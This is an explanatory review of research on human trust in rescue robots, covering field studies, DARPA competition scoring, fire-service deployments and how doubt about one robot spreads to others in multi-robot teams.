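Emergency crews often have to work with unfamiliar people and machines. Organisational researchers use the term "swift trust" for the provisional confidence that such temporary teams start with. The members have no history together, so they rely on substitutes such as imported information (for example, the reputation of the robot's supplier) and surface cues (the robot's looks and speed).

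Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, studied trust in robot teammates over four days in December 2023. They recruited 20 members of the public in a former department store in Bristol, along with a police officer and a firefighter. Most of the 22 had no experience of robots. Each participant worked with two small rovers, one with a red flag and one with a blue flag, to inspect an imaginary building for gas leaks after a fire. Two experimenters secretly drove the rovers, and nobody interviewed suspected it.

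Each participant walked around a space of about 200 square metres and scanned ten codes with a tablet. Five codes stood for safe valves and earned one point each. The other five stood for damaged pipes and earned five points each, but the participant had to call a rover and wait while it pointed its camera at a second code for ten seconds. For half the participants, the rovers stopped responding between the third and sixth minutes. The tablet displayed a warning of a "possible communications problem", and from then on it showed a message after every call that the robot was unavailable.

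In interviews after the mission, participants described relying on both kinds of substitute. One person assumed that the university would not have invited the public to use a machine that might fail. Another thought the rovers looked like well-made "little Mars Rovers", while a third dismissed them as "just some toys". Most people named capability as the most important part of trust, ahead of predictability. About a quarter chose integrity, and many others questioned whether the word applied to a robot.

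People whose communications had worked throughout rated their trust at 81.1 per cent afterwards on Schaefer's scale, compared with 60.5 per cent for those who had been cut off. Trust among those cut off had fallen about 13 points from 73.3 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant. Part of the final gap came from a rise in trust in the group whose communications had worked.

People's behavior changed less than what they said. The group that lost contact completed an average of 4.4 joint inspections, compared with 4.9 for the other group. That isn't strong evidence that people forgave the rovers, because they needed a rover to earn points for joint inspections. The group that lost contact also sent the rovers about 35 messages, compared with 12 from the other group. Milivojevic and colleagues had proposed treating a high number of messages as a sign that the robots seemed unpredictable,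 but people also press a button again when nothing happens the first time.

The interruption affected people's view of the rovers' character as well as their skill. Ratings of the rovers' integrity and of how well they acted as part of the team worsened compared with the other group. One participant first assumed a signal fault and began to wonder about integrity only after three or four unanswered calls. Another thought the rovers were being selfish, and others supposed they were "doing something more important". A message on the tablet had warned all of them of a possible communications problem, but a single warning was evidently not enough. An operator's screen should probably repeat the reason each time a call fails. Some people trusted the rovers again once they responded, though one who had seen them cut out for so long would only go back to "half trust".

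### Choosing the nearest robot

The two rovers were the same model, so their competence gave people little reason to prefer one. Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, report that 14 of the 22 participants chose which rover to call mainly by how near it was. The nearer rover was usually the blue one. The practice codes lay anticlockwise from the start, so people tended to set off in that direction, and the blue rover went the same way.

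Some people then found reasons to think the rovers differed. One said that the blue rover moved at almost half the speed of the red one, although their actual speeds were similar. Another felt that the blue rover was more dependable because it had followed them and worked "as a part of the team". Sending the closest drone to a room is sensible, but a researcher who treated that choice as a judgment of the drone's skill would be measuring the layout of the building instead.

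The Bristol group proposes that a robot should keep a person's trust good enough for the job, which requires a running estimate of that trust. Webb and colleagues therefore tested whether they could estimate trust from how a person and a rover move together. Participants wore hard hats with ultrasound beacons, and the rovers carried beacons too. The researchers compared the speeds of the person and the rover whenever they were within two metres of each other.

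Their measure, cross-approximate entropy, is low when two sets of movements follow similar patterns. The calculation takes a short stretch of the person's speeds and finds similar stretches in the rover's. It then checks how often the two still match one step later. In simplified form:

entropy = −ln(share of matches that continue)

The entropy is 0.22 if 80 per cent of the matches continue and 0.92 if only 40 per cent do. The higher value means the two are moving more independently.

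Among people who had lost contact, those whose movements became less synchronised with the blue rover after the interruption also tended to lose more trust (correlation −0.65). For the red rover, the correlation was −0.42 and not statistically significant. When communications were uninterrupted, the relationship was not significant for either rover.

This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. The tracking system lost data from two people, leaving ten in each group. With a sample that small, a correlation of −0.65 is compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to almost zero. The study also tested four correlations, and if none were real and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about 19 per cent of the time. Webb and colleagues point out that people may have struggled to get back into a rhythm with the rover after three minutes apart, whether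 they trusted it or not. Joint inspections could also have affected the measure, since the person and the rover both stood still during them. A better test would have people rate their trust several times during a mission and check whether synchrony falls before the ratings do.

### Sixteen searches by expert operators

The robots in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found their own way, unlike the Bristol rovers, which had no autonomy for people to judge. They were studied in 16 missions modelled on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2021. Teams of robots in the contest searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for hidden objects. The study used the system of the Australian team that came second.

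The first four missions were hour-long runs in caves in Queensland, and the researchers analysed the logs afterwards. The team found 16 of 44 objects, including two that the operator identified by inspecting the map. The operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, which raised the question of how much the operators were needed.

The other 12 missions addressed that question directly. Each lasted half an hour, on an outdoor course in Brisbane with barriers, ramps, stairs and dead ends. Three or four tracked and four-legged robots looked for 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. The two expert operators had each done about 100 earlier runs. An operator first ran a mission with the option to redirect or drive the robots, then watched the robots search the same course without help. Even in these unaided searches, the operator checked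 the robots' reports before submitting them, because the detectors raised many false alarms.

| Course and operator | Objects found with operator control | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
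| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects that the robots found after time had run out in one mission. The operators helped on either count, but most of the benefit came from a single pair of missions. In that pair, an obstacle had created a narrow gap, and the unassisted robots did not reach the part of the course beyond it. The totals for the other five pairs were 76 and 72. Operators therefore helped mainly by rescuing the occasional bad run, which the average of about two extra objects per mission does not show.

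The robots also covered 11 per cent more ground with operators in control (17,714 square metres, compared with 15,937 without) and travelled 14 per cent further. The safety crew recorded two emergency stops with operator control and three without, too few to show a difference.

The results on speed were mixed. Teams with an operator in control detected their first object sooner, after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds. But the operators then took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to open a report, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they were only watching, and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator opened the report more than ten minutes later and submitted it almost three minutes after that.

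The order of the missions may explain part of this delay. The operators always watched the unassisted robots second, after they had seen pictures of the same objects, and nobody had told them to keep the delay short. But they also rated the missions they controlled as more demanding, and one said that an operator using the joystick can do nothing else. At the apartment block, an operator steering the ground robot through a doorway may leave a drone's picture of a survivor unopened.

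### What operators learned by not taking over

The operators thought more highly of the robots after the unassisted missions. One said the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for". Another lesson was to "let the robots do their thing" and step in only for a clear reason. In one mission, an operator expected the robots to run short of time because of the route they chose, and was surprised when they covered the ground anyway.

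Even after 100 runs, the operators still had this to learn, because each takeover had hidden what the robots would have done. They had taken over partly because they didn't trust the robots, and at least once, in an earlier cave run, they took control from the autonomous software and damaged robots by rolling them over. Not every intervention reflected a judgement about the robots' skill. One operator attributed a stronger urge to intervene to a harder course or to being in a worse mood than the day before.

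The operators' new confidence depended on the conditions, which is close to what Lee and See call specificity. They still wanted to watch the robots in narrow gaps and on dangerous ground, and still found some of the robots' choices hard to understand. They had unusually good information for judging the robots, because they had just run the same course themselves. They also knew that 16 objects were hidden there, so they could tell when the robots had missed some.

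One operator recommended that new operators begin by watching an autonomous run. That seems an easy and useful form of training, provided they watch more than one, because the robots found all 16 objects in the last mission but only seven in the sixth.

The evidence for this change of opinion comes from interviews with two people, one of whom mentioned being on the team that set up the experiments. Robinson and colleagues did not ask them to predict how many objects the robots would find. Predictions before each unassisted mission would show whether the operators' estimates had become more accurate as well as more favourable.

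### The same patrol in a real and a virtual building

The staged fire and the virtual evacuations differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only the setting. Fourteen people guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of two patrolling robots. Another 14 did the same job in an on-screen copy of the buildings, where they moved at their own measured walking speed.

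Actors playing hackers tried to reach the servers, and participants could stop a hacker only by getting within a metre. The robots sent an alert to the participant's phone when they detected a hacker. The servers also heated up and needed regular venting, which participants could do from a monitoring room unless the temperature had passed 80°C. Each participant completed three 15-minute trials.

The two groups did not differ significantly in trust scores, performance or awareness of what was going on. In the last trial, people in the real building reported a higher workload (70 out of 100) than people at the screen (58). They found the job more physically demanding but less mentally demanding.

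The interviews suggest that the two groups viewed the robots differently despite giving similar trust scores. People in the real building called them "glorified security cameras" and "pagers", and liked to check alerts themselves. People at the screen more often described them as an assistant or a teammate, and said they would trust them with sensitive information. Those in the real building mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the video, while those at the screen patrolled. Several people at the screen complained that they moved too slowly, which may have affected how they planned their routes.

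One participant at the screen gave unusually good reasons for trusting the robots. The robots had raised no false alerts, and no hacked room had been found without a warning. A hacked server stayed hacked until someone fixed it, so a miss left visible evidence, unlike a missed survivor in a search.

The experiment found no significant difference in trust, but this does not show that the two settings are equivalent. With 14 people in each group, it would miss, more than half the time, a difference as large as the effect of robot performance in Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis. The interview findings also warrant some caution because the researchers who sorted the comments knew which group each person was in.

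Other comparisons that Dallas and colleagues review are mixed but mostly reassuring. One found no difference in trust between virtual reality, a screen and a real robot. In another, people at first behaved less trustingly towards a virtual robot than a real one, but the gap closed as they gained experience. A 2013 study of urban search-and-rescue tasks found that people had similar awareness of the situation in the virtual and real versions.

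None of this resolves the conflict over evacuation robots. Dallas and colleagues did not make the robots fail on purpose, and they compared trust scores rather than whether people obeyed a robot that had just made a mistake. A closer test would repeat the staged fire in a virtual copy of the building, with the same robot and exit sign and no direct question about whether to use the robot. If people followed the virtual robot too, the wording of the choice would explain the earlier gap. If they still abandoned it, physical presence would be a more likely cause, and researchers would have to be more careful about applying results from online games to real buildings.

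### Realistic settings, few responders

Only about 80 people worked beside real robots in these four studies, and the researchers identify just two as emergency professionals, a police officer and a firefighter in Bristol. Two people are too few to compare with any other group. The operators in Brisbane were experts in their robots, which is a different skill from running a rescue, and the participants in the study by Dallas and colleagues were about 23 years old on average.

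Training could change the results in either direction. A firefighter would probably look for the exit sign that Georgia Tech's volunteers overlooked, and would know that a silent radio often means a bad signal. But firefighters learn to follow instructions quickly under pressure, which might make them more willing to obey a robot that their own service had supplied.

An exercise in a realistic building can also use unrealistic robots. In the staged fire and in Bristol, hidden people drove the robots, so researchers had chosen the robots' mistakes. The Brisbane robots made their own mistakes, and a narrow gap there turned an ordinary run into a bad one. An online game with hundreds of players can measure how people respond to a known failure rate, but only with failures that its designer thought to include.

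Fire services already hold drills in which crews search smoke-filled buildings for dummies. Researchers could add a robot to some of these drills and study professionals at less cost than building a new exercise. Because the instructors know where the dummies are, they could also compare how many each crew thinks the robot found with how many it actually found.

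## Robot competitions and real emergencies

In the DARPA Triage Challenge, which the US defence research agency ran from 2024 to 2026, teams sent drones and ground robots into a staged disaster to find actors and manikins with simulated injuries and report on their condition. Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. Pamplin (2026), the doctor who manages the contest, explains that the actors wore chest straps that recorded their heart rate and breathing, while the organisers tracked each actor's position. The organisers could therefore count the casualties the robots missed and check a report of an empty room, which an operator at a real collapse usually can't do.

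### What the robots had to do

Some teams used only drones, others only ground robots, and others both. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system in which drones and ground robots work together, and the ground robots drive to each person to assess them. Cameras can estimate heart rate from tiny changes in skin colour, and breathing from small movements. Some robots also speak to casualties and use a language model to analyse the replies.

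The robots aren't allowed to touch anyone, so they can't feel for a pulse or turn a person over to look for a wound. A participant says in Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* that heart and breathing rates are easy to calculate in controlled conditions but very difficult to get in the field without contact.

The first event, in Georgia in September 2024, was fairly easy. Each course was run in daylight and had 9 to 18 casualties, who stayed still and well apart. Eleven teams attempted three courses, and DARPA averaged each team's best two scores. DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, won with 92.5 points. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, came third with 73.

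Six of the eleven teams scored zero on at least two courses, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition* results. Final scores left out each team's worst run, which made some teams look steadier than they were. A team called Chiron scored 71, 53 and 28, which gave it a final score of 62, but its average over all three courses was 51. Dropping a bad run is reasonable when the aim is to find promising technology, but a fire chief needs to know about it because the next emergency may resemble that run.

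Research papers can leave out bad runs too. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) analyses only the two courses, out of three, where the robots worked stably. Technical problems limited the data from the third. The paper discloses this, but its accuracy figures alone would give readers too favourable an impression of the whole system.

### Points for a correct assessment

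In 2025 the casualties were more numerous, with 18 to 30 on each course, and some walked about or lay partly hidden. The teams faced a plane crash by day and an ambush at night, with smoke on the courses. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for that year lists the points for each casualty:

| What the robot reported | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +5 | 0 |
| Severe bleeding, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
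| Breathing trouble, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Heart rate and breathing rate | +1 each | 0 |
| Injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs | +1 each | −1 each |
| Eye, speech and movement responses | +2 each | −2 each |

Speed could add another eight points, including five for assessing a casualty while treatment was still likely to help. A perfect early report was therefore worth 33 points, not counting points for noticing later changes.

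The penalties were too small to stop a team from profiting by guesswork. If a robot is right about bleeding with probability *p*, and an unanswered question scores nothing, its average score for answering is:

4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2

The robot gains points on average whenever *p*, its chance of being right, is above one third, so even guessing by coin toss earns an average of one point. Suppose that one casualty in five is bleeding severely. Software that always answered "absent" would be right 80 per cent of the time and earn 2.8 points per casualty, without identifying anyone who was bleeding severely. A detector that was right 85 per cent of the time would earn 3.1. The total score doesn't show how many bleeding casualties each one misses, which a medic would need to know to choose between them.

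The six leading teams appear here in order of their scores at night:

| Team | Ambush, night | Plane crash, day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 | 546 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 | 387 |
| RoboScout | 247 | 383 | 630 |
| DART | 192 | 536 | 728 |
| Chiron | 181 | 176 | 357 |
| PRONTO | 162 | 321 | 483 |

DART won overall but came fourth at night. UAS-DTU came sixth by day and second at night, one point behind the best team. The overall ranking would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a robot for a night search. One run on each course is also weak evidence, since a dead battery or a lost radio link could account for much of the difference between two teams.

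Finding people and assessing them are also separate skills. The University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that RoboScout won an award for finding the most casualties in 2025. The team still finished almost 100 points behind DART.

The people a robot misses may be those who most need help. In University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, RoboScout engineer Josh Gaus gives the examples of someone half-buried in rubble, hidden by foliage or missing a limb. He says that people recognise such cases easily but that robots may not: "If they haven't been shown something in a training data set, they'll miss it." A drone could therefore find nine casualties in ten and still be little help in finding the tenth. An operator who has watched it find people lying in the open has learned little about how well it finds people under slabs.

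### The price of a false alarm

For the final, in November 2026, DARPA split the work into four tests that it called gates: finding casualties, sorting them quickly, assessing their injuries in detail and measuring their vital signs. This makes the scores more useful to someone who wants a robot for one of those jobs. In its rules, DARPA (2026) scores the first gate by adding up results every five seconds over a 15-minute run:

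score = 100 × sum of (casualties found so far − 0.5 × false alarms so far) ÷ (total casualties × number of five-second intervals)

A negative result counts as zero. In a hypothetical 15-minute run with 20 casualties, one team finds 12 of them at the five-minute mark, raises four false alarms at the same time and finds nobody else. The false alarms reduce its net count to 10 out of 20 for the last two thirds of the run, so it scores 33. A slower team finds 18 casualties at the ten-minute mark with no false alarms, but it scores 30 because its 18 out of 20 counts for only the last third. The faster team wins even though it misses eight casualties and the slower team misses two.

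That order might be right if most of the casualties were bleeding heavily, but wrong if they were trapped but stable. A rescue service can't tell from the score alone, so it should ask for the number found, the number missed and the times.

Under the formula, a correct report adds one to the count and a false one subtracts half, so a team gains on average by reporting any sighting that has more than a one-in-three chance of being a casualty. DARPA further discourages guessing by limiting the number of reports without telling teams the limit in advance. The drone software in the earlier example was well worth using to narrow a search, but it would score zero at this gate because so few of its alerts were true.

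### Rules that discourage takeovers

DARPA wanted to measure the machines rather than their operators, so the rules forbid team members to mark a casualty on an image or to confirm or reject the software's assessment. The assessment results, at least, therefore show the machines' skill. In the 16 underground missions described earlier, by contrast, operators checked every report before submitting it.

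Team members may still steer the robots, and officials time how long they do so. A supervisor who steps within four feet of the base station table adds at least one second to the team's total. To reach the later rounds, robots had to operate autonomously for at least 60 per cent of each run through the first three gates.

These limits make takeovers a poor measure of trust, because the number of takeovers depends on the rules as well as on operators' opinions of the robots. In the rounds with medics, a team earned 15 extra points, on a scale of 100, if its machines ran autonomously for at least 60 per cent of the time. In a 30-minute run, that allowed 12 minutes of manual control. An operator who had used 11 of them would have a strong reason to leave a struggling robot alone, however little they trusted it. Another might hand control back early to protect the bonus.

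### Medics beside the robots

Medics first worked with the robots at the 2025 event, in a separate exercise that DARPA (2025) describes as preparation for the final. Four teams took part, including RoboScout and DART. The University of Maryland reports that US Army medics used a phone to follow the casualties RoboScout's drones had detected, while the team's robot dogs called out to the medics and listened to their answers.

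In the final, these joint runs counted towards the result. The medics entered five minutes after the robots started, having looked at the robots' reports. A phone on each medic's vest showed, at a minimum, where the casualties were, which were urgent, and which had severe bleeding or trouble breathing. Teams had at least an hour beforehand to show the medics how to use the display. That is probably long enough to learn the display, but medics can't learn much about the robots' mistakes in that time unless the team also shows them its test results.

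As in a search, misses would be harder to notice than false alarms, because a medic sent to a healthy person finds out at once, while one steered away from a bleeding person may find out late or never. A medic could therefore finish the run annoyed by a few wasted walks but unaware of a much worse error.

DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights for the joint score. Half of the score depended on how quickly and accurately the robots located and sorted the casualties, 20 per cent on how many severely injured casualties the medics treated in time, and 30 per cent on choosing whom to evacuate. The score did not measure how often medics accepted the robots' assessments, so a team could do well because the medics relied on good reports or because experienced medics ignored bad ones.

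Battelle (2025) came closest to describing the medics' opinions, saying in a press release that DART had earned "high praise from medics who tested it" in staged emergencies. The release gave no ratings, no number of medics and no example of a medic overruling the system. The medics may well have been impressed, but Battelle was announcing a victory and had little reason to quote any who weren't.

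The contest could produce much better evidence, because DARPA tracked the medics by GPS and knew each casualty's true condition. If medics regularly walked past people whom the robots' assessments on the phone wrongly marked as non-urgent, that would suggest overtrust. If they often stopped to check people correctly marked as non-urgent, that might suggest undertrust.

Distance would complicate the comparison. People in the Bristol exercise mostly called whichever rover was nearer, and a medic may treat the nearest casualty first for the same reason. The best cases to study would be those where the robots sent a medic past one casualty to reach another. A short interview afterwards could establish whether the medic believed the assessment, did not see it, or was following a rule from training.

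### The 2026 final

RoboScout won the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge and its $1.5 million grand prize, after finishing third in 2024 and second in 2025. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a simulated tornado that had just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or wandered around asking for help. RoboScout used drones of its own design together with three Spot robot dogs from Boston Dynamics.

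The scenario was much harder than the daylight courses of 2024, on which more than half the teams failed to score on two runs out of three. Robots that could manage it had become more competent at triage, so findings about how people treated the weak robots of ten years ago may not apply to them. Operators gain less from double-checking a good robot and get fewer chances to see it fail.

But a win shows only that one team's robots did better than another's, not how many more people medics would save with the robots than without them. To measure that, DARPA would have to send comparable groups of medics through the same scenario, some with robots and some without. Medics would also need to know whether RoboScout's robots missed casualties in the basements more often than casualties in the open.

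### Clearing the way

The triage robots are not allowed to dig or move rubble, so their contest offers no evidence about whether a robot could clear the apartment block's blocked stairwell. An older competition, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, did include clearing debris. It followed the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan and required robots to work in places built for people. At its trials in Florida in December 2013, 16 teams attempted tasks such as climbing a ladder, opening doors and driving a vehicle, according to Electronic Design's *Rescue Robots Roll Toward A $2 Million Prize* (2014). In the debris task, a robot had to pull pieces of wood away from a doorway and then go through it.

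Human operators did much of the thinking for the robots in the competition. *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the fourth-placed team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used "assisted perception and assisted planning", in which a person helped the software to interpret the scene and decide what to do. Success at a task such as clearing a doorway therefore depended on the combined skill of the robot and its operators.

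At the DARPA finals in June 2015, 23 teams competed and a South Korean robot won, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). Teams could now either clear the rubble or cross it. Both options are sensible if the robot only has to reach the other side, but a robot that climbs over the debris leaves the way blocked for a stretcher, and finishing times don't show which method a robot used.

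Neither version tested the judgement of whether a piece of debris is holding something up, which is the hardest one in a real collapse. Loose planks in front of a door are safe to pull in any order, so an operator who had watched a robot clear them quickly would have reason to trust its grip, but not its choice of which slab to move.

Robots with arms are now commercially available, though people still direct them. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security brought responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess Cerberus, a version of Spot with cameras, an arm and room for environmental sensors. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes responders moving it remotely into an area to observe conditions from a safe distance. The department tested it with portable radio networks, which makes sense because responders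 can't drive a robot remotely deep inside a building without a signal.

### At fires, collapses and searches

Contest organisers reward autonomy. For example, XPRIZE (2026) included a track for autonomous wildfire response in an $11 million competition that ended in September 2026. Fire departments have been more cautious and have tended to start with robots that a person steers. They first use them for jobs that would otherwise put a firefighter in danger, such as looking inside a building or spraying water.

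In 2020, the Los Angeles Fire Department began using the Thermite RS3, a tracked vehicle with a water cannon that a firefighter drives by remote control. Paris firefighters had used a similar machine, Colossus, inside Notre-Dame cathedral during the fire of April 2019, when falling debris made the nave too dangerous for crews. After a parking garage collapsed in Lower Manhattan in April 2023, the New York fire department pulled its crews out of the unstable building, sent in a robot dog with a camera and then flew drones inside to search.

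Commanders in Paris and New York, like the soldier who always sends a robot to the bomb, would have had good reason to use a robot even if it was only moderately skilled. People still made the most important decisions, including when to withdraw crews and when it was safe to go back.

Many earlier deployments were disappointing. Small tracked robots searched gaps in the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001 and found no survivors. They may still have searched well, since there may have been nobody alive in the gaps they could reach. At Fukushima in 2011, operators lost a robot called Quince inside a reactor building after its communication cable failed. The cable failure gave them a reason to doubt how far the robot could go, but not its camera or tracks.

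Software has begun to help with searches for missing people by examining drone photographs. In July 2025, mountain rescuers in northern Italy found the body of a climber missing since the previous September after software picked out a red helmet in drone pictures. People chose where to fly and which of the marked spots to examine more closely. The find shows that software can detect a small patch of unusual colour among thousands of rocks, but it is little evidence of how well the same software would find a person in grey clothing or under trees.

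Texas A&M University's CLARKE software grades the damage to each building after a disaster and colours the buildings on a map. According to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026), users from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico have trained on it. This is good evidence of interest, but attending a course doesn't show that someone would send a crew to a building because the map coloured it red, or skip one because the map did not.

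### What an incident log leaves out

A log from a real emergency can show that a drone took off at ten past four, searched the third floor and landed 20 minutes later, but it seldom shows what the operator expected the drone to find. The operator may have thought the drone would find anyone who was there, may have thought it searched poorly but was better than nothing, or may have had no opinion and been following the commander's order.

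How the commander responds to the drone's report is more informative. A commander who marks the third floor as clear and sends the crew elsewhere has relied on the report. A second search could reflect either distrust or a department's rules, and a busy commander is unlikely to write down which.

Publicity further distorts people's estimates of how often the technology succeeds. Suppose rescuers use software to scan drone photographs in 50 searches, and it finds the missing person in five. Newspapers report all five finds but only five of the other 45 searches. A firefighter who read every article would count five finds in ten searches, a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 10. Neither percentage measures the software's competence, because in some searches the person was never in the area the drone photographed.

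Published accounts can favor successful robot deployments without anyone being dishonest. A reporter has more to write about when a drone finds a missing person, alive or dead, than when it flies over an empty hillside. Suppliers and universities naturally announce successes, and a department that has spent public money on a robot may prefer to discuss the day it helped. Responders may then form their first impression of a robot from these accounts.

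Spectacular failures also attract attention, so the bias does not always favour the robot. A robot dog falling down the stairs makes a better video than a drone flying smoothly over a survivor.

Departments could correct some of this by adding two things to their records. Before a robot goes in, the operator could record the chance that it will find a person who is there. After crews finish at the site, someone could review the robot's route and video and note anyone it passed. Most emergencies would add only one or two cases, but departments that pooled their records for several years could compare operators' estimates with the robots' results.

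## Teams with several robots

The operator at the apartment block directs a drone and a ground robot, and a larger collapse could involve more robots from several departments. If the drone overlooks someone, the operator has to decide whether to doubt only the drone or the ground robot too. Colleagues elsewhere in the building will have their own opinions of both robots, and somebody has to decide which robot gets which job.

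### When one machine's failure counts against the others

People show component-specific trust when they judge each machine by its own record, and system-wide trust when they judge all the machines together. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, Keller and Rice (2009) tested which kind of trust people show. Participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with an aid that reported faults, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). The aids were 75, 85 or 100 per cent reliable. An unreliable aid lowered people's trust in a perfectly reliable one beside it.

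With two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system. Rice and colleagues describe later experiments with four and eight gauges, in which one faulty aid still made people doubt the rest. With eight gauges, this doubt spread more when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed faults.

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment closer to emergency work, in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. The students could accept a label or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, one drone was right 70 per cent of the time and the other three were always right. Those who were given no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally and checked their labels about equally often.

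Other students knew each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer. They distinguished the faulty drone from the others better in their trust ratings, but their own accuracy improved only slightly. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), apparently an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that a faulty drone still lowered informed students' trust in the three perfect ones and led them to check more photographs. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) likewise reports that information and feedback improved people's performance with four gauges, although they still largely treated the aids as one system.

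Pooling the robots' records leads an operator to trust some robots too little and others too much. If Shaw's four drones handle equal numbers of photographs, they are right 92.5 per cent of the time overall. An operator who applies that figure to each drone undertrusts the three good ones by 7.5 percentage points and overtrusts the faulty one by 22.5. *Robots engage face-processing less strongly than humans* attributes such pooling to people's unfamiliarity with robots or lack of motivation to tell them apart.

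Some spread of doubt from one robot to another is reasonable, however, because machines can share a fault. In an invented example, two drones run the same software, which has a one in five chance of containing a serious bug. Each drone misses half of the people it flies over if the bug is present, and one in ten if it is not. Before any tests, the chance that a drone will miss a given person is 18 per cent. If one drone then misses a dummy, the probability of the bug rises to 56 per cent, and the chance that the other drone will miss a given person rises to 32 per cent. But if the first drone missed the dummy because of a dirty lens, the chance for the second drone should stay at 18 per cent.

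In two online surveys, Rice and colleagues found that people who imagined one device failing also trusted unrelated devices less, such as the landing gear or the brakes. Some of the 94 participants in one survey imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and some of the 120 in the other imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning. For comparison, the rest imagined the same journeys without a failure. Shared causes may explain part of the result, since a passenger could sensibly take the masks as a sign of poor maintenance. Doubt spread most among people who said they felt negative about automation that fails, while age, income and experience with automation did not predict it. Shaw's informed students had less reason to doubt the other three drones as they did, because they knew those drones were always right.

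People can also come to doubt a whole swarm, a group of robots that coordinate with their nearest neighbours, because some of its robots are degraded. In an online experiment reported in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) found that people were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its robots were degraded, even after allowing for how many targets the swarm found. Some caution is justified, since broken robots may be a warning of worse to come, but Capiola and colleagues worry that people will abandon a swarm that still works.

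### What keeps doubt from spreading

In the plant studies that Lee and See review, by contrast, people kept their trust in the controllers that still worked. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, tested whether giving each component its own voice would help people judge the components separately. Their 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. The automation worked perfectly at first, then became only 60 per cent reliable in one room. Trust ratings changed for every room when a single voice spoke for all four, but trust fell only for the faulty room when each had its own named assistant and voice.

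Students in both groups reduced their use of the faulty component only. Those who heard a single voice therefore changed their opinion of the other three rooms but not their behaviour there. Shaw's students, by contrast, changed their behaviour and checked the good drones' photographs too. One reason may be that students could easily see whether the kitchen light was right but had to spend time on a photograph to verify a drone's label.

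Making robots look different may not be enough to stop doubt about one from spreading to the others. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck and others in which four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, yet people trusted or distrusted them as a group. Participants probably saw them as four versions of the same thing. A drone and a ground robot differ much more, in both function and appearance, so doubt may spread less between them. Shaw leaves open whether a mixed team would have this effect. Until someone tests it, separate names, voices and records for each robot are an easy precaution.

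Designers sometimes want people to judge a system as a whole rather than part by part. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works. Similarly, if a ground robot steers by a drone's map, an operator who finds the map wrong should stop relying on both robots.

### Learning from a teammate's report

Operators also form beliefs about robots they haven't worked with, because colleagues tell them about their own experience. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, a paper on what they call the trust inference and propagation model, extend the Beta model to include such reports. Each person's trust in each robot is still α ÷ (α + β). After working with the robot, the person updates both numbers:

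α increases by *s* × share of successes

β increases by *f* × share of failures

After hearing how much a teammate trusts the robot, the person updates only one of them. If the teammate trusts the robot more than the person does:

α increases by *ŝ* × trust in the teammate × (teammate's trust − own trust)

If the teammate trusts it less:

β increases by *f̂* × trust in the teammate × (own trust − teammate's trust)

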